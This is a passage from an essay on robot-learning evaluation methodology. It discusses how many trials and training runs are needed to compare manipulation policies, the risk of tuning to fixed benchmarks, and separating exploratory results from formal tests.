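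More informative measures can also reduce the number of trials needed. *PhAIL* compares the whole distribution of completion times, counting an unrecoverable failure as an infinite time. With 25 to 30 trials per object, this distinguished two pairs of policies that success rates could not. But the test detects any difference between the distributions, including one where the first policy is faster and the second more reliable. It also doesn't reduce the number of training runs, so the cost objection remains largely unanswered for large generalist policies.

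A second worry is that fixed tests reward narrow tuning. It dates back at least to a 1990 workshop at NASA, whose programme included the questions "Is standardization premature? Will it stifle creativity?" In *Collected Notes from the Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop* (edited by Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1991), Paul Cohen and Adele Howe warned that researchers aim for the benchmark and then treat any other behaviour as a bug, even if it might have suggested a new hypothesis.

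The eight steps fix the procedure but not the task, which partly answers this. Developers can still tune their robots to a known set of starting conditions, which is partly why Ankile and colleagues used new ones in each round for two of their three tasks. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) analyses a compromise in which laboratories comparing robots share only some of their test arrangements. The shared arrangements make the comparison more precise, and the others test whether a robot copes with arrangements its developers have not seen.

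At the 1990 workshop, Jaime Carbonell, Tom Mitchell and Allen Newell proposed a more radical remedy. The developers would be told the task only when the clock started, and could then change the system as they liked until it worked by itself. The system would be judged by its diversity, meaning the set of tasks it could be made to do in an acceptably short time, including the time the developers spent working on it. Developers would gain little by tuning the system to a single task, because they could not start on that task until the clock was running. But the result would measure the developers' skill as well as the system's.

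Some researchers object that early work needs exploration rather than tests. Pat Langley made the related point at the same workshop that in a young experimental science, it may be enough at first to learn that one method beats another under certain conditions, and precise predictions can come later. Development also involves far too many decisions to run a full comparison for each. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from the REAL-I Challenge, reports that robot trials are too costly and sparse to guide them all.

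This is a good argument for exempting exploration from the protocol, but not for presenting exploratory results as a test. A team can try twenty ideas with five trials each, then apply the protocol, with new trials, to the one it wants to publish as an improvement.

A few trials can be enough to show a large improvement between two finished policies, and a sequential test such as the one by Snyder and colleagues can stop early. A comparison of learning methods also needs enough training runs. If two methods are equally good and each has three runs, every policy from one will beat every policy from the other 10% of the time, but with four runs each, the chance falls to about 3%. A laboratory that expects a very large difference could therefore plan four runs per method and only ten trials per policy, which takes about 19 robot hours. If every policy from method A then beat every policy from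 method B, that would be significant evidence that A is the better method.
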